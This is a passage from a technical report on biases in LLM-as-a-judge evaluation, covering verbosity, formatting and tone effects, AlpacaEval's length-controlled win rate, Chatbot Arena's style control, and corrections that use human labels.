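Every model scored higher when asked for detail and lower when asked for concision. The request for detail, a single sentence in the prompt, lifted Claude 2.1 from below the standard versions of Mixtral and GPT-4 to well above both. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14.3 points, about six times the largest gain that Song and colleagues recorded on AlpacaEval from switching to sampling.

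Alpaca 7B gained little, even in relative terms. Asking for detail raised its odds of winning by about 12%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 Turbo. Perhaps Alpaca had little to add, or perhaps it didn't follow the instruction. If it had little to add, the judge was responding partly to content.

These results show that the judge is sensitive to the amount of detail, but not how much of that sensitivity is bias, because a detailed answer from GPT-4 Turbo may well be more useful than a terse one.

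### Padding answers and cutting them short

Soumik (2026) built two sets of answer pairs in *Judging the Judges* to separate padding from real completeness. For the padded set, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. For the truncated set, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete.

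| Judge | Padded set: basic prompt | Padded set: step-by-step reasoning | Padded set: reasoning, rubric and both orders | Truncated set: chose the complete answer (basic prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

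All five judges recognised the complete answers, but a judge that always picked the longer text would also have passed that test. The padded pairs are more informative, and the judges disagreed on them. With 50 pairs, the standard error of each score is at most 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore clearly favour padding, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude under the basic prompt are compatible with no preference. Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, but the gap between Claude and Llama is about three times the standard error of that gap.

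The judge's prompt also affects this bias. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o moved from neutral to a clear preference for the longer version, and Claude's score changed sign. Asking a judge to reason more is a common remedy for bias, but here it helped only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only slightly, under the combined prompt.

In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik initially scored verdicts by the position of the answer instead of its length, and concluded that every judge preferred concision. The corrected figures overturn that conclusion, although one summary sentence in the paper still states it. The test also assumes that an ideal judge would call each pair a tie, but some readers might find the elaboration helpful.

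*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, and distinguishes bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the mistake has made an error. A judge shows bias if it first picks the better answer, then switches to the other when an irrelevant feature changes.

They started from pairs in which people had chosen a better answer. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash made the better answer less wordy and the worse one more so, while trying to preserve the content. Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the original human choice, which left 291 of 500 pairs. They did the same for attractive formatting, which they call "beauty", and kept 304 pairs. The bias score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the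 rewriting. These are the results for eight of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B (trained as a judge) | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
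| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |

A judge's accuracy doesn't predict how well it resists length bias. On the original versions of the length pairs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally accurate, at 89.0% and 88.7%, but length flipped nearly three times as many of o4-mini's correct verdicts as Claude's.

Some verdicts would flip after any rewriting, because judges are inconsistent on close calls. The number of flips from wrong to correct helps to show how many. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, a net loss of about 2% of all verdicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22%. Much of Claude's apparent bias could therefore be inconsistency, but most of GPT-3.5's can't be. The filtering also discards pairs in which the extra length misled Gemini 2.5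 Pro, which probably makes judges with similar preferences look better than they are.

### Formatting, tone and facts

In Soumik's tests, formatting affected verdicts more than length did. Each judge compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (markup for headings, bold text and bullet points), once in each order. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

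Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of these pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time on those pairs, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two raters are very few, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, but that can't explain a gap as wide as the one for the Gemini models. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. Some of this may be sensible, since a list of steps helps more in a calculation than in a story.

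Feuer and colleagues compared how much bad style lowers an answer's score with how much a false statement does. They took Arena-Hard answers from a version of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, altered every answer in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini score them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact changed | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
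| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The losses are relative, so a 63% loss would cut a 40% win rate to about 15%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize unconventional style heavily but major factual errors only lightly.

The changes were not equally large. In the published sample, the factual edit reverses one recommendation in a long plan for building a chatbot, while the sarcastic version rewrites nearly every line. The concise version also lost content, because its instructions were to remove helpful tips and code comments. These percentages therefore don't measure how much factual error a judge treats as equivalent to a given change in style. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the number of false statements and the number of sarcastic sentences in steps.

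Feuer and colleagues asked for a friendly tone in their instructions to the judge, so it was following those instructions when it penalised sarcasm. But they also listed conciseness as a virtue and told the judge not to favour longer answers, and the compressed answers still lost 63%. The small loss for false statements is harder to classify. If GPT-4o-mini did not detect them, this was an error in Zhou and colleagues' sense, not a bias. Either way, a model could become less truthful and lose little on this benchmark.

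### Does style drive the verdict?

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate five qualities before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between models' scores on each quality and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues took this as evidence that judges give style and completeness the most weight.

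The correlation could also come from what psychologists call a halo effect, where a general impression of a person spreads to ratings of specific traits. The same judge gave the style rating and the overall verdict in a single reply, so a judge that favours an answer overall might also rate its style highly. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would then remove most of the remaining noise and push the correlation towards 1, even if style had no influence on the verdict.

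Several details favour the halo explanation. In a factor analysis of 12,000 ratings by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all loaded heavily on one factor. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.8 between correctness and style in individual comparisons, although the judge had instructions not to mix the criteria. Its instructions for style also said to mark down long lists and generic introductions, yet the highest-scoring model wrote the sample answer about the chatbot, which opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of lists. When Feuer and colleagues made the vocabulary repetitive, which the style criterion explicitly discouraged, the score fell by only 8%.

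The near-perfect correlation therefore shows that the style rating contained almost no information beyond the overall verdict, but it can't show which caused the other. Rewriting answers is a better test because the researchers control what changes, and the results of those tests show that tone can decide a verdict. A separate judge that rated style without seeing or giving an overall verdict would help settle how much style matters in unedited answers.

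### The case that length wins because it carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only a surface sign of what judges reward. They split the quality that a judge *e* sees in an answer *z* to a prompt *x* into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured with a form of entropy. On this view, long answers win because they usually contain more information. A judge that preferred them would be working as intended, and correcting for length would penalise models for being informative.

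In their most direct test, they pasted together three copies of GPT-4 Turbo's answer, which tripled its length without adding information. With GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, the win rate fell below the 50% that a single copy would get. Answers full of trivia and digressions also did badly. A judge that rewarded length alone would have preferred both kinds of padded answer.

Hu and colleagues then used the theory to write a better prompt, in which they asked for a richly detailed answer with every part relevant and logical. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%, about four points more than a prompt for detail alone. The same prompt raised Llama 3 70B from 34.3% to 56.5% and Qwen1.5 72B from 28.3% to 48.9%.

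They also had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts in five length ranges and compared the results with the usual baseline, which averages 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

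The longest answers contained the most information by this measure but scored below the next-longest group. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers are less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. Human raters in the same study also favoured the detailed answers, choosing them over the baseline 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the judge.

This theory is strong when an answer adds relevant facts and the judge is capable. It explains why GPT-4 Turbo rejects repeated text, why its preference for length eventually reverses, and why the request for detail might help a knowledgeable model more than Alpaca 7B. But the theory is hard to refute as stated. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept an answer, so they can attribute any unexpected loss to low desirability after the fact. Their entropy measure also doesn't distinguish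 useful facts from irrelevant or false ones.

Several judges have favoured longer answers even when the extra text was only padding, and that preference is a bias. When Hu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the judge, it strongly favoured the repeated copies. Saito and colleagues describe a similar result from the MT-Bench researchers, who repeated items in lists. The trick worked on GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time, and on GPT-4 less than 10% of the time.

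More capable judges can resist obvious repetition but still prefer fluent padding that stays on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Soumik's expanded answers, which were meant to add no new facts. By contrast, when Feuer and colleagues added lists of references to a model's answers, GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by almost half and often called the references unnecessary. These judges apparently reward padding only when it looks like part of the answer.

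Extra information can also be useless to the person who asked. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to say whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words about context, nuance and respectful discourse, while human raters preferred the shorter baseline. The longer answer contained more text that was new in a statistical sense, but the question needed little more than a yes or no.

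Even where the argument holds, a gain that comes from a prompt, like GPT-4 Turbo's 20 points, is not evidence for a training method. The preference for detail also affects best-of-n. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest on average, its ordinary answers second, and its concise answers lowest. A team that uses such a model to select answers will tend to submit longer ones.

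### What current judges do

The most reassuring recent result comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that verbosity bias is now much smaller than in 2023.

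That conclusion is difficult to reconcile with tests of the same models. The table sets the correlations beside the results described above.

| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length and verdict | Soumik: padded pairs, basic prompt | *PRIMEAPE*: preference for length beyond people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +9.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.010 | not tested | +11.3 points |
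| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | no figure |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | no figure |

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. MT-Bench pairs often differ a great deal in quality, which may leave little room for length to matter, while Soumik's pairs differ in little besides length. A judge can also be biased and still show a correlation near zero. If the better answers in a set are longer, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation, so one near zero could mean that the judge undervalues complete answers. Norman and colleagues used a single judging prompt, and Soumik's results show how much the prompt can matter.

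All 21 correlations are also suspiciously small, within one standard error of zero (about 0.02 for MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs). The calculation might be responsible. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and if the sign of the length difference changed with the order but the coding of the verdict did not, a real preference would cancel out. Until someone checks this against the individual verdicts, the result is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

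Other 2026 studies still find that longer answers do better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on one set of questions, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. In simulated six-turn conversations, the difference was 3.00 places. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since a longer medical answer may include a warning that a shorter one leaves out. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen judges strongly prefer longer answers to research questions. Modifying the judging procedure to reduce length bias changed at most 3% of verdicts.

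An old bias figure therefore can't replace a new measurement. Zhou and colleagues found a figure of 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 11%, and newer judges aren't always more resistant. The figure can also change with the judging prompt, the language and the topic. But old figures remain relevant where the old judge is still used. Yuan and colleagues scored their 2026 training method with GPT-4 Turbo, so the 14-point effect of asking for detail applies to their judge.

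A team can measure its own judge's bias by padding some of the tested model's answers and running them through the same judging prompt. With about 400 pairs, the team could estimate Soumik's score to within 0.1, compared with almost 0.3 for the 50 pairs in the original test. Judging each pair in both orders would take 800 verdicts, slightly fewer than one AlpacaEval run.

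## How length and style corrections work and where they fail

Measuring a judge's bias shows how far to trust its scores. Length and style corrections are meant to remove that bias statistically, by estimating how much length or formatting contributed to the finished verdicts and subtracting that contribution.

### The length-controlled win rate, step by step

AlpacaEval's correction is a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms. For a tested model *m*, the baseline *b* and a prompt *x*, Dubois and colleagues use three terms:

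$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{a_m-a_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{c_m\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(g_m-g_b)\,h_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO formula. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, and sd is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The coefficient *c_m* sets how much length counts for this model. In the instruction term, *h_x* describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and *g* describes how much a model's results depend on that difficulty.

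The tanh function flattens large differences in length. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline gets a value of 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give almost 1. Making a long answer even longer therefore adds very little to the predicted chance of winning.

The software fits the formula in two stages. It first estimates the difficulty *h_x* of all 805 prompts from the verdicts on every model on the leaderboard, with the factor *g_m* − *g_b* fixed at one. It then keeps those difficulties and fits the remaining three numbers for each model separately, choosing the values that make the judge's recorded preferences most probable. With 128 models, the procedure estimates 1,189 numbers from 103,040 verdicts. Because the second stage fits each model separately, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. A small penalty on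 large coefficients helps prevent overfitting.

To get the corrected score, the software sets the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long on every prompt, and averages the predictions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(a_m-a_b+(g_m-g_b)\,h_x\big)\big]$$

In an invented example that omits the instruction term, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the standardised length difference is 1 on every prompt. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the sum is 0.21, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 55%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, which lowers the win rate to 40% and turns the model's win over the baseline into a loss.

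The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping two models gives scores that add up to 100%. The fitted terms also predict the results of comparisons that nobody ran. Claude 3 Opus and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 have corrected scores of 40.4% and 30.2% against GPT-4 Turbo. Without the instruction term, the formula implies that Claude would win about 61% of comparisons with the June 2023 GPT-4. This prediction assumes that preferences are transitive, but as noted earlier, judges' preferences may not be.

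The regression estimates the length coefficient from one model's own results. The coefficient is positive if the model wins more often on prompts where its answers are long relative to the baseline's, which is not quite the same as the judge preferring longer answers. If a model padded every answer to be two or more standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh would be close to 1 on every prompt. The length term would then be almost constant, and the regression could hardly separate it from the model term. The penalty on the length coefficient would shift the effect of the padding towards the model term, and the correction would not remove it from there.

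### What it achieved

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction on the answers they had collected by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across models, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from about 25% of their average to 10%.

The table gives the corrected scores for all six models. The last two columns compare the odds of winning with the detailed and the concise instruction, so a value of 1 would mean the instruction made no difference.

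| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Odds ratio, raw | Odds ratio, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

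The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral and very well for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, much of the effect remains, and their ranges barely shrink in percentage points. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still adds five points, enough to match the standard version of GPT-4. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the correction may be incomplete, and these figures can't distinguish the two. Either way, adding one sentence to the prompt changed a corrected score by more than most new training methods' lead over their rivals.

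The correction also changed the rankings on the leaderboard. GPT-4 (0613), whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. Proprietary models generally wrote shorter answers and moved up, while some openly released models moved down.

### Two simpler corrections, and an attack

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two others that users of the benchmark had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate is the raw score divided by a logistic function of the average length difference.

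All three corrections brought the ranking somewhat closer to Chatbot Arena's. They differed more in how easily a developer could manipulate them.

| Score | Variation across the three instructions | Points gained by the truncation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

In the truncation attack, a developer keeps the answers that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length and cuts all the others down to a few characters. Nearly all the short answers then lose and nearly all the full-length ones win, so a plain regression attributes the losses to brevity and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the length correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing only the length coefficient reduced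 the corrected score to 12.2%, because the regression then attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty was weak enough that ordinary models' scores barely changed.

The length-balanced score is much more vulnerable to the attack, which raised it from 3.7% to 44.5%. The score gives equal weight to the ruined answers and the intact ones, however few are intact. Averaging a win rate near zero on the ruined answers with one near 90% on the intact ones gives roughly the observed score.

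This attack failed as a way to cheat, though, because even the unpenalised score of 25.9% is lower than the length-controlled scores of the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard, whose unaltered answers score between 30.2% and 38.1%. The experiment still shows how the regression can go wrong, and the same thing can happen to a lesser degree without an attacker. The length-normalised score resisted truncation better, but it lacks the symmetry of a win rate and removed less of the variation between instructions.

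Length is also only one way to influence a judge. Researchers have since reached a top length-controlled score by giving the same unrelated answer to every prompt.

### Matching the baseline's length

Regression predicts which answer a judge would prefer if both were the same length. Hu and colleagues instead had the judge compare answers of similar length. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the baseline answers described earlier, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to fit five length ranges, each spanning 200 words. It compares each of the tested model's answers with the baseline answer in the same length range.

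In the tweet example from the previous section, GPT-4 and the human raters no longer disagreed when the baseline answer was as long as the rambling one. Both rejected the rambling answer.

Hu and colleagues then compared win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three instructions. The third, which they call "Quality Enhancement", is their improved prompt from the previous section.

| Instruction | Raters, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Raters, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
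|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable because the length-controlled scores differ from the raters' choices against the usual baseline, by as much as 24 points for concise answers. But this comparison isn't a fair test of the correction. The raters saw answers of very different lengths, while the length-controlled score estimates the result for answers of the same length. If people prefer the longer answers, the two should disagree.

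A better standard is how often raters preferred the answers to the matched baseline. By that standard, the length-controlled score is 5.6 points too high for concise answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the quality prompt. These errors are smaller but not negligible. For the quality prompt, the corrected score ranks the answers slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones, but raters preferred them to baseline answers of similar length almost 59% of the time. This suggests that the correction removed an advantage that raters could see.

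Part of that advantage may come from weak opponents, because a model that has to meet a word count may write a worse answer than it would without one, a limitation Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Each range is also broad, so a 20-word answer can face one of 190 words. The opponent's strength now also depends on the tested answer's length, because the judge rates GPT-4 Turbo's longer answers far above its shortest ones. A terse model and a wordy model may therefore both score 50% on AdapAlpaca without being equally good.

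### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters have tastes in presentation too, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for them on Chatbot Arena. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for each measured feature of style:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

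The strengths *s* are the models' ratings, *f_k* is the amount of feature *k* in an answer, and γ_k is that feature's weight. LMSYS used four features: token count and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing the difference by the sum of the two answers' values makes it relative. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

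The software fits strengths and weights together from all the votes. All models share the same weights, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. When a model pads every answer, its rating is therefore less likely to include the effect of the padding, because votes on other models also help determine the weight given to length.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the regression attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

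Some models' ranks changed considerably. The table gives each model's overall rank with no correction and with three versions of the correction, then its rank on a subset of hard prompts before and after the full correction.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
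| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, lost the sixth place they had shared with much larger models. ChatGPT-4o stayed first overall under every version. Although length has the largest weight, controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, and controlling for length alone moved it two. A feature's effect on a model's rank depends on the feature's weight and on how much the model's use of it differs from that of other models. Claude 3 Opus probably used unusually plain formatting.

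Arena's description of its public data says it now publishes rankings with and without style control for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The style-controlled version appears to be the default for text. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would default to the formula without style control "while we study search specific style effects", which suggests that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena's current FAQ also describes style control as part of how votes are converted into ratings. Anyone comparing an Arena rating from early 2024 with one from 2026 should therefore check whether each is style-controlled.

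Arena's *Sentiment Control* expanded the list of features to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of how positive the answer sounds. In May 2026, Arena added two features for votes from ordinary chats converted into comparisons, where voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. The correction for position is better justified than the one for length. If the software assigns the sides at random, the left-hand answer is no better on average, so any advantage it has is bias. Length isn't assigned at random, so longer answers may win partly because they are better.

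Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time. Its rankings come from people who vote during their normal use of a chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI's regression controls for length, markdown and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second to seventh.

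### What the equal-length comparison leaves out

That last drop illustrates a general problem. A model that reasons first takes longer to reply, and the reasoning may also improve the reply. If slower replies tend to be better, the regression can attribute some of the effect of quality to response time. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a long wait with a thorough answer, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the preference.

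LMSYS gives a similar warning about length. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right, so a voter who chooses it may not care about length. The regression includes only the token count, so it attributes the win to length. AlpacaEval's instruction term partly corrects for this by accounting for prompts on which most models do better or worse against the baseline. It can't account for everything particular to one model, such as a tendency to write more on subjects where its answers are better.

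If the length coefficient is too large, the correction penalizes models with longer answers than the baseline too much and favors models with shorter answers too much, as in the truncation attack. Since most models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard wrote less than GPT-4 Turbo, favoring short answers too much may be the more common error there.

Even with a perfect estimate of the length effect, we wouldn't know how much of it to subtract, because some of the extra text may be a real improvement. In the invented example, length contributed 0.61 to the sum. If a share *u* of that contribution reflects useful content, a fair score would be σ(−0.4 + 0.61*u*). This gives 40% if none of the extra text is useful, 48% if half is, and 55% if all of it is. We can't estimate *u* from the verdicts and word counts. Setting it to zero gives the length-controlled win rate and setting it to one gives the raw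 win rate, so for a model that writes more than the baseline, the two rates are better read as the ends of a range than as a wrong and a right answer. The range depends on how accurately the length effect is estimated, and it doesn't cover other biases.

It is also odd to judge a model at a length it doesn't use. Falcon-7B-Instruct averaged 478 characters per answer, less than a quarter of the baseline's length. Its corrected score is a prediction about answers as long as the baseline's, which it seldom gave and might not be able to write well. Because there are so few such answers, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces that curve with averages over bins of length difference, on the grounds that the right shape is hard to know in advance. Binning avoids assuming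 the wrong shape, but it doesn't add data at lengths the model seldom produces.

One check is to use only prompts where the two answers are about equally long. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which re-examines published claims that one model beats another, did this for its AlpacaEval claims, with a tolerance of 25% in character length, and also ran a regression for each model. The results varied by claim. The subset uses only answers the model actually gave, but it may contain few prompts, and those may not be typical. It is reassuring if the subset and the regression agree, but a disagreement is a reason to distrust both.

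The length-controlled win rate removes the effect that its formula attributes to length, which can be larger or smaller than the actual length bias. Some papers still overstate what it does. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), for example, states that it "removes the length bias".

Correcting for length leaves other biases in place. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much judges favour their own answers and those of related models, and adding a term for length to the regression hardly changed the estimates. Dubois and colleagues compared the scores of five models under three judges. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 45.5% with Mistral Large judging itself. The models kept the same order under all three judges, but a win rate that can vary by 17 points with the choice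 of judge is not an absolute measure of quality.

### Correcting with human labels instead

A different kind of correction needs no list of biases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has people label a small sample of the comparisons and uses it to estimate two rates. The sensitivity is how often the judge picks the tested model when people do, and the specificity is how often it picks the opponent when people do. If people prefer the tested model in a share *w* of all comparisons, the judge will prefer it in a share

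$$p=\text{sens}\cdot w+(1-\text{spec})(1-w)$$

and solving for *w* gives the corrected win rate:

$$w=\frac{p+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%, the correction lowers a judged win rate of 55% to 45%. In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the data as the labelled sample, the method reduced the average error for all six models.

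The labels have to come from the systems being compared. Suppose a team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then changes a decoding setting so that answers get longer but people don't like them more. If the judge's specificity falls to 60% on the longer answers, the judged win rate rises from 55% to 60%. Correcting that score with the old rates would give 55%, ten points above the true win rate of 45%.

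*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) avoids this by having humans score a sample of answers from each condition. In its simulated example, a student tests a plain-writing mode that improves answers by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also shortens them. The judge scores longer answers higher, which almost cancels the gain, so the judged scores show no measurable effect. Prediction-powered inference corrects this by taking the average judge score over all answers and adding the average of human score minus judge score in the labelled sample. This recovered the improvement without the student having to identify length as the problem.

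Both methods replace the judge's taste with the raters' taste, including any taste for padding.

### Why temperature and best-of-n survive the correction

Length correction can't remove the effect of a decoding choice that improves answers without changing their length. Suppose a model's answers and the baseline's are all exactly 300 words long, so the length-controlled win rate has no length difference to correct. Best-of-16 with a selector that ranks answers as the judge does would still beat a single draw from the same model 94% of the time. The selector can choose the most accurate or most confident-sounding answer without choosing a longer one. Temperature can also change an answer's quality at a fixed length, as when one unlikely token breaks a program.

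Real scores follow the same pattern. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 2.4 length-controlled points on AlpacaEval from sampling. About three quarters of Samba-CoE's gain from best-of-16 remained after length correction, and its answers had become only 7% longer. A length correction could remove the whole effect of a decoding choice only if that choice affected the judge through length alone. Raising a length limit might come close, but some answers would also be more complete.

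Adding temperature to the regression as another feature would not help either. The term *a_m* in AlpacaEval's formula belongs to a leaderboard entry, which combines a set of weights with a decoding setting. If an entry used temperature 0.7 throughout, a temperature feature with coefficient *k* would add 0.7*k* to the sum on every prompt. Lowering *a_m* by 0.7*k* would cancel it exactly, so every value of *k* fits the verdicts equally well. Length does not have this problem because it varies from prompt to prompt within an entry. Separating the effect of temperature from that of training requires running the same weights at more than one temperature.

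## What agreement with human raters shows

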